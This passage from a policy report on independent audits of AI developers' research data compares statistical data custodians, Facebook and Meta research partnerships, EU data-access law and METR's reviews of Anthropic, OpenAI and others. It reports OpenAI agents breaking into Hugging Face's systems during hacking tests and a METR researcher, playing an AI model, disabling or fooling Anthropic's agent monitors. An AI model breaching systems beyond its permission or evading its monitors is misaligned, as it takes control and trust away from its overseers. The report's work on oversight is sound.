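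The guide's advice on combining the dimensions is harder to defend. It lets a custodian consider each dimension separately before judging them together, so the designer of a secure facility can make assumptions about the researchers' training and incentives. When someone uses a borrowed login, those assumptions no longer hold. The custodian has lost control over who gets in, and the facility's technical controls give the intruder the same access as a trusted researcher. Custodians therefore need to consider which protections would fail together.

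The objection about time also has some force. UK Biobank still has to make sure researchers delete data they downloaded years ago, from projects it approved when re-identification technology was weaker. Its committee complains of a lack of hard evidence on the risk of re-identification and wants research that takes future AI models into account. The Five Safes don't prevent a custodian from reassessing a project, but the custodian may not think to do so after approving it.

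Some risks of disclosing AI developers' records fall over time, while others rise. A figure for computing power may be harmless after two years. A log with the project names removed may become easier to interpret once the company publishes a paper on the same work, or once a better model can match the log to the paper. A custodian should therefore reassess old releases and stored logs on a fixed schedule.

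The Five Safes framework can't replace the law, so a custodian of AI developers' data would need a statute or contract to set its obligations. That document should state minimum protections, such as a check on every output before release and logins that are each assigned to a named person. A promise to follow the Five Safes would be too vague for a company to enforce.

### Political pressure and lost staff

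A custodian also needs money, staff and enough independence to publish unwelcome results. On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labor statistics, hours after her bureau published weak employment figures. He claimed without evidence that they were rigged. The head of an agency that audited AI developers could likewise be dismissed over a finding that embarrassed the government or a company it favoured.

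The agencies have limited legal protection from interference. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Statistical System* (2024) describes how the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees them through an office whose head the president appoints. In 2023 OMB proposed a rule that would give each agency its own website and budget request, independent of its parent department. The rule might make interference easier to notice, but it wouldn't stop a president from dismissing an agency's head.

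Staff shortages caused most of the disruption to researchers. Most US statistical agencies lost 20% to 30% of their workforce in 2025, according to Federal News Network's *‘Bedrock’ federal data sets are disappearing, as statistical agencies face upheaval* (2025). The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics manages the common application process. Its *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) lists four agencies that stopped reviewing applications, postponed their application window or withdrew datasets.

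In July 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended access to all its restricted data except six datasets from its long-running surveys of young people. Those six had attracted about 80% of applications, so most new applicants would have noticed little difference. But the Bureau also cancelled pending and ongoing projects that used the suspended datasets, except for some ongoing work on fatal injuries. At the tax authority's statistics division, a hiring freeze prevented researchers from starting projects approved in 2024.

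Across all the agencies, researchers submitted 317 applications in 2025, down from an average of about 437 a year over the previous two years. NCSES attributes the pauses to staff and resource constraints and does not suggest that anyone stopped a project because of its findings. But a government that wanted to avoid an awkward report on an AI developer could stall the audit by leaving the custodian short of staff, without ever forbidding it.

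The agencies' legal duties didn't prevent the pauses. The 2022 memorandum that set up the common application process requires OMB to work with an agency that fails to meet its obligations. In 2025 OMB responded with guidance on how to notify applicants and report progress. OMB also prepares the president's budget, so it isn't well placed to defend the agencies against cuts. A custodian for AI records should have money for an entire audit before the audit begins, and auditors should have a right to finish work that the custodian has approved.

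Published results need protection too. In January 2025, several news outlets reported that datasets had disappeared from Data.gov, the federal government's public catalogue. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data* (2026) notes that the law covers how agencies add information to the catalogue, but not whether or how they may remove it. An AI custodian could protect its reports cheaply by depositing copies with libraries in several countries on the day it publishes them.

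### Approval times and model turnover

Even without these interruptions, approval is slow by the standards of AI research. NCSES reports that in 2025 the average review took 53 days when one US agency controlled the data and 129 days when several had to agree. Both averages are within the official limits of 84 and 168 days, although some applications at the paused agencies exceeded them. Applications that needed approval from a body outside the process, such as a state government, have no limit and took an average of 196 days between December 2022 and December 2025.

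AI models change faster than this. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, the median leading model stays in first place for about seven weeks. The table adds the six weeks that FSRDC tells researchers to allow for output review and compares the total with those seven weeks.

| Who must approve | Average review | Including output review | Number of seven-week periods |
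|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 53 days | 95 days | 1.9 |
| Several agencies | 129 days | 171 days | 3.5 |
| A body outside the process | 196 days | 238 days | 4.9 |

So even the quickest route would take nearly twice as long as a typical model stays at the top of the index. The real gap is larger, because these totals leave out the researcher's background investigation, the delivery of the data and the analysis itself. An audit of an AI developer may also resemble the slower cases if the developer's customers and suppliers have to approve it.

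How much the delay matters depends on what the audit is for. If an auditor confirmed in December that Anthropic had correctly calculated its 26% figure for August, readers would still have reason to trust the company's method, but they would learn much less about its current research. Anthropic's figure rose by about 25 percentage points in the six months to August, and at that pace it would rise another 13 points in 95 days. A government that wanted a warning of sudden acceleration would get it too late.

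Most of this work can be done before an audit begins. A custodian could give standing clearance to a group of auditors, who would complete background checks and training and renew them periodically. The UK's five-year accreditation of researchers is a precedent. The custodian should clear more auditors than it expects to need, so that someone is available when a conflict of interest rules out the first choice.

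The company and the custodian could also approve the questions in advance. These might include what share of tasks AI led, how often people had to step in, and how long similar tasks took with and without AI. The questions should refer to whatever models the company's researchers are using, because a list that named one model might be obsolete within weeks. The custodian could approve each table's layout at the same time, including the groups it compares and the minimum number of researchers in each. Output reviewers would then mainly check new numbers against rules already settled.

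With that preparation, an audit might take four weeks. After the developer closed its records at the end of a month, the auditor would spend two weeks on the analysis. The custodian would review the results in the third week, and the developer would have the fourth week to object to disclosing specific secrets. This schedule is illustrative and would work only if the records arrived in a consistent format and the custodian had enough reviewers.

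If questions were approved in advance, the company would also know what the auditor was going to measure. It could assign AI the easiest tasks, or divide one long task into several short ones to raise the success rate. The auditor should therefore wait until the month has ended to choose which tasks to examine, and compare the results with records that are harder to manipulate, such as computing use.

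The auditor also needs permission to follow up what she finds. If she discovered that a developer's logs left out failed experiments, the Census Bureau's tight limits on a project's scope would be a serious problem. The advance approval should cover any question about where the records came from and what is missing from them, so that she can investigate the gap the same day.

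## What happened when companies opened user data to researchers

An AI developer that let outsiders study its own records would be both custodian and respondent. Social media companies have been in that position. Facebook, now Meta, has run two large projects that gave academics data on its users, and EU law now requires the biggest platforms to open their data to researchers. In 2025 OpenAI published a study of how people use ChatGPT. The data in these cases describe users rather than research staff, but each company knew its data far better than outsiders did and cared what those outsiders would find.

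### Social Science One

In April 2018, shortly after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of Facebook users' data, Facebook promised to give academics data for research on elections and misinformation. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford created Social Science One to run the project. *Social Science One set to release massive trove of Facebook data* (2018) compared its launch that July to an early Christmas for social scientists. Charitable foundations would pay for the research, and academics would propose their own questions and publish without Facebook's approval.

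Facebook still controlled when the data arrived. In January 2019 Social Science One reported that the company needed more time because of privacy concerns. By August the foundations were threatening to withdraw unless Facebook delivered the data by 30 September, according to Poynter (2019). In the meantime, Social Science One announced a more limited dataset, which covered about 32 million web links but showed only how often people had shared them publicly.

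The full dataset came out in early 2020, nearly two years after the promise. King and Persily announced in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that it contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links. Researchers could now see how many people had viewed a link as well as how many had shared it. Messing (2020) explains in *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release* that his team at Facebook built the dataset and the software that protected users' privacy.

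The software added random noise to the numbers under differential privacy. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, warn that this noise can make an effect look smaller or larger than it is, or even reverse its sign. In the simplest case, a researcher estimates how one quantity depends on another, and only the second contains noise. Her estimate shrinks by the factor

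V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of the true values and N is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, a true effect of 0.6 will look like 0.3. As long as she knows N, she can correct the estimate, although it will be less precise.

In September 2021 the New York Times reported that Facebook had left about half of its US users out of the data it gave researchers. These users' activity gave no clear sign of their political leanings, so they may well have read different news from the users who remained. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the dataset didn't match a report on popular posts that Facebook had published the month before. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. By then academics had been using the data for over a year and a half without being told of the error, so they couldn't have corrected for it.

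Even if the omission was innocent, an outsider found it only because Facebook happened to publish a second set of figures. An audit of an AI developer could easily run into the same problem. Researchers who rarely post on Slack could be missing from Anthropic's index, much as politically quiet users were missing from Facebook's data. The auditor should check the sample against the payroll before calculating anything.

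### The 2020 election study

For the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and a group of academics tried working as one team. Two professors who had chaired Social Science One committees, Natalie Stroud and Joshua Tucker, chose 15 colleagues, and Meta had no veto over their choices. The academics and Meta's researchers designed the studies together and registered their plans before they had the data. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company.

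*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports that the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and that Meta couldn't block any results. Meta could review each paper before publication, but could request changes only to protect personal or confidential information.

In their own experiment, the team paid 27% of 19,857 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest a smaller amount to deactivate for one week. Staying off Facebook reduced political participation, mainly online, but had almost no effect on polarisation. The sample was more than ten times larger than in any earlier deactivation experiment the team knew of, and Meta's records showed how much time participants actually spent on Facebook.

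The academics never held the raw data. Meta's staff did most of the initial analysis, while the academics reviewed the code, watched results appear on a shared screen and, where possible, repeated the work on data without personal details. In a study of political advertising, this arrangement led to two incidents that an AI auditor should know about.

The first concerned how many minutes a day people used each platform. The team had planned to report these figures, but Meta considered them commercially sensitive. The researchers instead divided each person's use by the sample average, which still let readers compare light and heavy users. An AI developer could similarly disclose each team's computing use relative to the average across teams, without revealing how many processors the company owns.

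In the other incident, someone attached the wrong advertising details to the Instagram records. By the time the researchers noticed, the project had cut the links between records and accounts to protect users' privacy, so they could recover the correct details for only 13% of the Instagram participants. A custodian of AI developers' records should therefore keep any linking codes in secure storage until critics have had time to challenge the published results.

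### Independence by permission

The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, whom Meta didn't pay. He attended 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read drafts, e-mails and contracts. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him for *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* when the first four papers appeared. Wagner considered the research rigorous and trustworthy but didn't want other projects to copy the arrangement. He concluded that the academics had "independence by permission" because Meta decided what they could study and see.

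For example, Meta let the academics switch off existing features but didn't let them design new ones to test. It also refused to give one team individual data on who followed whom. After *Science* accepted that team's paper, one of the academics said he or she regretted not being able to use network data. A Meta researcher replied that the team could have, because another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. He couldn't tell whether this exchange was an example of that or a misunderstanding.

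Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the experiments first, and had told Wagner that these were the least likely to find large effects. As a result, the first headlines were favourable to Facebook. Wagner didn't accuse the company of planning this, because experiments were also quicker to analyse and editors at leading journals like them. But a paper describing Facebook's whole information system would have taken much longer, so it had to wait.

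Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claims that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner's account doesn't support the claim that their independence was full. He also thought some of Meta's claims about the results went further than the papers did, and *Science* also objected to those claims. Meta had wanted to publish its interpretation before the papers came out, but held back after Stroud and Tucker protested.

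### The feed that changed during the study

One of the first four papers, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), compared Facebook's usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses the posts, with a feed that showed the newest posts first. People with the newest-first feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

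The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In early November Meta introduced 63 emergency measures, some of which made the algorithm show less unreliable news. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the measures had changed the feed used as the comparison, and that the experiment's paper hadn't reported this. It estimated that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% while the measures were probably in force.

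Guess and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, or 59.1 units for every 100. The emergency measures could have affected 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they caused the whole 24% drop on those days, then by a rough calculation the ordinary algorithm would have averaged about 68 units, and the gap would have been 32% instead of 41%. The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the two papers use different measures of untrustworthy content and a surge of false election claims may have hidden part of the drop.

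The original authors replied that they had compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that their conclusions still stood. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that they also agreed readers shouldn't apply the findings to the algorithm at other times. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Wagner told the editor of *Science* that the company had announced them publicly but the research team hadn't discussed them much.

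The reply is fair, since an experiment can only test the feed that exists, but it doesn't address the critics' main point, which was that the academics had fixed their plans in advance while Meta could still change its product. Bagchi and colleagues note that a company could use this freedom to look better when it knows researchers are watching. They don't claim that Meta did so in 2020, and a disputed election seems enough reason for emergency measures.

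Bagchi and colleagues discovered the drop with the Social Science One dataset, and Meta neither took part in their study nor reviewed it. Despite its faults, the earlier project thus gave outsiders a way to check the later one. Bagchi and colleagues also report that Facebook hasn't updated the dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to check a study of more recent years.

The same emergency measures affected the project's latest paper, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*. For three months the team removed posts by repeat spreaders of misinformation from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users, and found no effect on their attitudes. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) points out that this removed only about three of the 250 posts a typical Facebook participant saw each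 day. The study also counted a source as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it at least twice, so it left out sources they had missed. The paper came out more than five years after the election, after Meta had ended the US fact-checking programme that the experiment depended on.

AI developers change their internal tools at least as often as Facebook changed its feed. If a company gave its researchers a better model halfway through an audit, or imposed new security rules as OpenAI did in August 2026, the auditor could mistake the effect for a trend. The developer should give the auditor a dated list of these changes, including any it makes after learning of the audit.

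### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use

In *Grounding AI Policy*, Nicholas (2024) found no public example of an AI company sharing usage data with outside researchers. One option he proposed was a data clean room, a secure environment where outsiders can run calculations on records without seeing them. Later that year, *Clio* (2024) described a similar system at Anthropic, but for the company's own use. Software sorts conversations with Claude into groups, and only summaries of those groups leave the secure environment. A few authorised employees can open individual conversations.

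OpenAI went a little further in September 2025 with *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Aaron Chatterji, David Deming and colleagues. AI models classified the messages, so no researcher had to read them. To learn how people in different occupations used ChatGPT, the team linked some users' accounts to employment data in a clean room. The researchers couldn't see individual records and received results only for groups of at least 100 users. The organisations that supplied the data had to approve the code before it ran.

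An auditor could use the same technique to link a developer's task logs to its staff records and find out whether senior researchers gain more from AI than junior ones, without seeing who they are. But she would have to lower the minimum group size from 100. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that minimum rules out few comparisons, while a developer with 500 researchers could form at most five separate groups that large. In the imaginary audit with five teams, no team had 100 researchers who did tasks without AI, so only the company-wide estimate could have met the minimum.

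The clean room protected users' privacy, but it didn't make the researchers independent of OpenAI, which employed most of them. Even with outside researchers, a company that had to approve their code would have a say over which questions they could study. This is less worrying than letting the company approve results, because it has to decide before it sees them, though it might guess what they will be. If an auditor asks how often people had to step in to help an AI agent, the developer can predict that the answer will be unflattering. A custodian should therefore publish every refusal to approve code, with the reason.

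### A legal right to the data

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its Article 40 gives researchers two ways to obtain data from these services. They apply directly to the company for publicly visible data, and go through a national regulator for anything else (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

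For non-public data, the regulator checks that the researchers are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and need it to study "systemic risks" to the EU, such as threats to elections or to children. It then sends the company a formal request. According to VBB's *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025), the regulator also decides how the researchers will get access, taking into account personal data, trade secrets and the security of the service. Access can be through a secure environment much like a research data centre.

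The company has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request. Article 40 allows this only on the grounds that the company doesn't have the data, or that providing it would create significant weaknesses in the security of the service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. The company must also propose different data or a different form of access that would meet the request. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. The detailed rules also provide for mediation, as Hogan Lovells outlines.

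This is a better trade-secret rule than a right to redact finished reports. The company has to object before the research begins, so it can't use secrecy as an excuse to remove a finding it has just read. It also has to offer an alternative instead of simply refusing. But the alternative may leave out the most revealing data. A developer asked for its agents' task logs might offer monthly averages, and a regulator without machine-learning staff might accept them.

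The regulators' route opened only on 29 October 2025, so there is little experience of it yet, and it isn't clear how strictly regulators will judge trade-secret claims. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells applicants in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether public data would be enough.

### What happened to requests for public data

The record for public data is longer and not encouraging. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for breaking the EU's Digital Services Act. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) attributes €40 million of the fine to failures in researchers' access. The Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of applications, although Marsh and Seiling note that anyone could buy equivalent access for $5,000 a month. The German outlet Netzpolitik reports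 in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission also treated a wait of more than two months as an unlawful delay.

Researchers can also go to court. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to the platform's public data until the end of June, for research on the Hungarian elections. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) explain in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the ruling lets researchers sue in the country where they are based. The organisation had lost an earlier case about the German elections because the court thought it had waited too long to sue.

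In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promises to give researchers free access, process applications faster and stop forbidding them to scrape public data. Samuel (2026) welcomes this in *X's Data Access Remedies* but warns that the Commission disclosed few details. He cites a tracker of researchers' correspondence with platforms, in which X had given no applicant direct access.

Successful applicants may still receive incomplete data. Stravato Emes cites studies in which the platforms' research tools left out about half of what users saw on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's main feed. One reason may be that the DSA never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit this by taking the word to mean ready-made, anonymous statistics. A law on AI audits should list the records it covers, including raw task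 logs, failed runs and the instructions that researchers gave to AI agents.

Article 40 will soon apply to at least one AI developer, OpenAI, because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The DSA has no separate category for large AI services, according to a conference speaker cited in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). The extra duties normally begin four months after a service is told of its designation. Researchers will then be able to request the kind of data that OpenAI chose to analyse in 2025. They probably won't be able to request data on the speed of OpenAI's research, because Article 40 covers the risks of the public service and not how the company develops its models.

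### What a company can influence without a veto

| Case | Who chose the questions | Who ran the analysis | Who could block publication | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Science One | Academics, within the limits of Facebook's dataset | Academics | Nobody, once they had the data | Long delays, noise, missing users |
| 2020 election study | Academics and Meta together | Mostly Meta's staff | Nobody, though Meta could request confidentiality changes | No raw data for academics, feed changed during the study |
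| ChatGPT study | OpenAI and its academic co-authors | The same team, in a clean room | Probably OpenAI | Outsiders can't check the results against the messages |
| DSA Article 40 | Researchers, with a regulator's approval for non-public data | Researchers | Nobody at the company | Refusals, delays, incomplete data |

There is no public evidence that a company stopped a finished paper in any of these cases. A ban on companies vetoing papers is still necessary, but it would have prevented none of the problems in the last column. The companies influenced the research much earlier, when they decided what to record, which records to include, when to deliver them and how much to explain. Most of these decisions had a plausible innocent explanation, such as privacy law or a technical fault, so an outsider could rarely prove that a company was protecting itself.

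An agreement with an AI developer should therefore cover the earlier stages. It could set a delivery date, require a complete list of the company's relevant records, and oblige staff to mention useful data even if the auditor hasn't asked for that exact file. Employees who do so would need protection, which Wagner recommends for researchers at social media companies because they know the data best and have the most to lose by being frank. An observer like Wagner would also be worth paying for, since the public knows about the missing network data and the order of the papers only because someone outside the team was allowed to watch.

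A legal right to data mainly changes what happens when a company refuses access. Social Science One's funders could only threaten to stop paying for research that Facebook didn't need. Under the DSA, a refusal can lead to a fine or a court order, and the company can't end the arrangement when the findings become awkward. But researchers with a legal right still may not know which records exist, and enforcement can be very slow. The duty to share public data took effect in 2023, and the Commission accepted X's remedies only in July 2026. AI developers would release and replace several generations of models in that time, so an auditor would need a quick court order like the one in Berlin more than the threat of a large fine.

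## What outside reviewers have seen at AI developers

The academics who worked with Facebook studied the company's users, but a few outsiders have now studied AI developers themselves. No law like the Digital Services Act entitled them to access, so each developer set the terms in a private agreement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, has described several of these agreements. Three of its engagements in 2026 show how much access companies will give reviewers voluntarily.

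### A survey of 16 people at Anthropic

The outside review closest to an audit of research speed concerned Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly because the model couldn't yet replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to show whether it could, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that survey closely.

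The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 49%, so even a unanimous result would have given little information about the risk.

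Eleven people ticked that box and five didn't. Anthropic then messaged the five, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It announced that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. It told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

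Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could move the result only toward less risk. One of the other 11 may also have misread the threshold. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. An auditor would want to read the messages or talk to the five people without their managers present.

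The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff read in the opening lines that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a higher level of risk in or out, and a heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR has run controlled trials on software developers' productivity, and because of them it also doubts that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

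If the Census Bureau's rule for small counts had applied to employees, the 11 and the five would both have become "fewer than 15", and nobody could have reported that one answer was missing. An auditor therefore needs permission to say that a company miscounted a single person, as long as she doesn't reveal who it was.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because it had tested the model itself and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It also pointed out that AI could accelerate research enormously without fully automating it. People could still choose the direction while AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, and progress could become dangerously fast. METR recommended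 that Anthropic track algorithmic efficiency and research spending, two of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose.

The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic sent a small METR team a confidential document with the survey questions, an internal review of the risk report and some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. In an earlier review at Anthropic, METR (2025) had also interviewed key employees. METR published the new review on 8 May, nine weeks after it started. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

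Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information from METR's review, and METR could say whether it had done so. Anthropic made no redactions. It could also block the whole review, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. This made blocking it harder, because people would have asked what had happened to it. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting a critical review appear. But a reviewer who knows that a company can stop publication may soften a draft before the company sees it. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

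METR published two versions of its review and recommends the original. There, METR assessed Anthropic's report as received and listed the miscounted answer as a significant issue (METR, 2026). The updated version omits that issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, but an appendix explains what changed. Auditors of research-speed data should also publish both versions, so that a company can correct a mistake while the record of it stays public.

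### Four companies in one report

METR began a larger pilot in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning text a model produces before it answers). Each also supplied confidential information on how its staff used and monitored AI and on trends in the pace of progress, so METR had seen some research-speed data from four competitors.

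The public saw much less. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved the confidential facts that METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. A company could redact any non-public information about itself or have METR present it anonymously. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. The executive summary says capabilities are advancing rapidly but doesn't give any company's speed-up.

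METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents facts without attributing them to specific companies. It reports that agents did significant engineering work "at AI companies", and that the companies' monitoring systems were of "variable quality". It describes incidents that companies reported privately to METR alongside others from public sources. It also reports some facts about all four companies together. For example, none of their most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, and the companies said they hadn't intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible.

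These two kinds of statement protect companies very differently. Readers told that monitoring varies in quality know that at least one company has a weaker system than another, but not which. A statement about every company gives no anonymity, since readers learn the same fact about Google as about Meta. The companies had approved the disclosure, so METR broke no promise. But if one had refused, METR couldn't have written "three of the four" without making readers wonder about the fourth. An auditor who wanted to report that AI led at least a tenth of the research at every developer would have the same problem.

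METR did name a company in one case. One of its researchers had spent several weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Playing the part of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. An Anthropic employee had started this collaboration separately from the pilot. This result was more informative than "variable quality", but it embarrassed only the company that had volunteered for the test, and companies have a good reason not to volunteer if auditors name only those that do.

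A company could also leave the pilot silently at any time before it approved the release of confidential information. Readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. If six developers let an auditor measure their speed-ups and the two with the least flattering results left, the remaining four would make the industry look better than it is. In a proper audit, the auditor should announce at the start which companies have joined, and later report any that leave and when. Companies might then be less willing to join, which is probably why METR offered the silent exit.

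No company had the right to approve the final report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements under which companies reviewed and approved certain reports.

The report begins with what METR calls a redaction summary statement. According to this statement, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. Without it, readers couldn't tell whether a company had removed a trivial detail or the main finding. The Census Bureau's "D" serves a similar purpose for a single number.

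But readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. METR admits that it removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims and didn't qualify the statement. Readers interested in a different question, such as how fast research is going, can't tell whether those details would have helped. The statement also covers only information that a reviewer saw and a company then removed, so a company that never supplied a set of logs would still get a clean statement. An auditor could add a count of redactions by type, such as seven about computing power and five about training methods, while revealing very little.

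### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI later invited two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, to investigate with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August and describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

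The agreement covered seven questions and 18 days of activity. It left out earlier incidents, a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to fix the problem. The reviewers were originally going to spend two days on site. After they questioned how OpenAI had assembled its datasets, the company invited them back for two more days. They then pointed out that the data were still incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts during a third two-day visit.

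OpenAI deserves credit for responding to the complaints. A fixed two-day visit would have produced a report based on much worse data, and readers might never have known. An audit agreement should therefore let the auditor extend her visit if she finds a gap, without a new invitation from the company.

The three reviewers couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, in six days. Even if they had all spent eight hours a day on the premises only reading, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000, so it depended on the company under investigation for the computing it needed. An auditor who delegates reading to agents should at least test them on some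 transcripts that people have already read, to see how much the agents miss.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private report to the company had contained more than 100. METR paraphrased others in curly brackets to show where it had changed the wording. If the two sides had been unable to agree on how to describe an important redaction, the redaction summary statement would have said so. According to the published statement, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the report notes.

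METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. A redaction summary statement doesn't cover such changes. Moving the worst fact from the first page to the tenth can leave readers less worried, even if the report keeps every fact. An audit agreement could limit the company's comments to correcting errors and identifying secrets, and let it publish any objections to the tone in a separate reply.

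OpenAI's own report on the incident drew partly on METR's work, but METR didn't see the report before publication or check its claims. Readers could easily miss this and assume that outsiders had confirmed OpenAI's account too. An auditor who verifies one part of a developer's post about research speed should list the figures she didn't check.

### The three engagements under the Five Safes

| Dimension | Review of Anthropic's report | Four-company pilot | Visit to OpenAI |
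|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | One section of a risk report | Risks from agents used inside the companies | Seven agreed questions about 18 days |
| Safe people | A small METR team under a mutual non-disclosure agreement | METR staff under agreements with the companies | Two METR employees and one from Redwood |
| Safe settings | Documents sent to METR, and a shared Slack channel | Access to internal models | OpenAI's offices |
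| Safe data | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, some monitoring results | Raw reasoning, and information on AI use, monitoring and pace | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning |
| Safe outputs | Veto and redaction right, neither used | Approval of confidential facts, but not of the report | Redaction of any non-public information |

The companies made the kind of trade-off that the Five Safes framework recommends. Anthropic sent documents outside the company but did not share its staff's messages. OpenAI showed the reviewers raw transcripts, but only in its own offices, and it strictly limited what they could quote.

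The big difference from a research data centre is that OpenAI, the respondent, set every control. By limiting the review to seven questions, it also decided which embarrassing questions would go unanswered. Confidentiality alone can't justify that limit, because OpenAI could have answered more questions and redacted any secrets.

### Why METR accepted these terms

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) use the August visit as an example of how little authority AI auditors have. They criticise the short visit, the narrow scope, the redaction right and the fact that the reviewers couldn't question the main model involved. (OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use that model either.) They also note that California's frontier AI law didn't require OpenAI to report the incident, because the law covers only a narrow set of "critical safety incidents".

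Goyal and her co-authors simulated audits to see which kinds of access helped most. When an auditor was estimating whether a model treated two groups differently, extra data and computing power helped more than deeper access to the model. When the auditor was trying to catch a developer who passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another, access to the model's internals helped most. Both experiments used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so they aren't direct evidence about company records. Still, it seems plausible that an auditor could check the average in Anthropic's index with enough genuine logs, but would need access to the systems that produced the logs to find out whether someone had altered them.

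METR says it is cautious because it depends on good working relationships with the companies and doesn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says these concerns affected its judgement. In the four-company pilot, it pushed back only on redactions that met a fairly high bar. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Any careful reviewer drops weak claims, but METR doesn't say whether it applied the same test to flattering ones.

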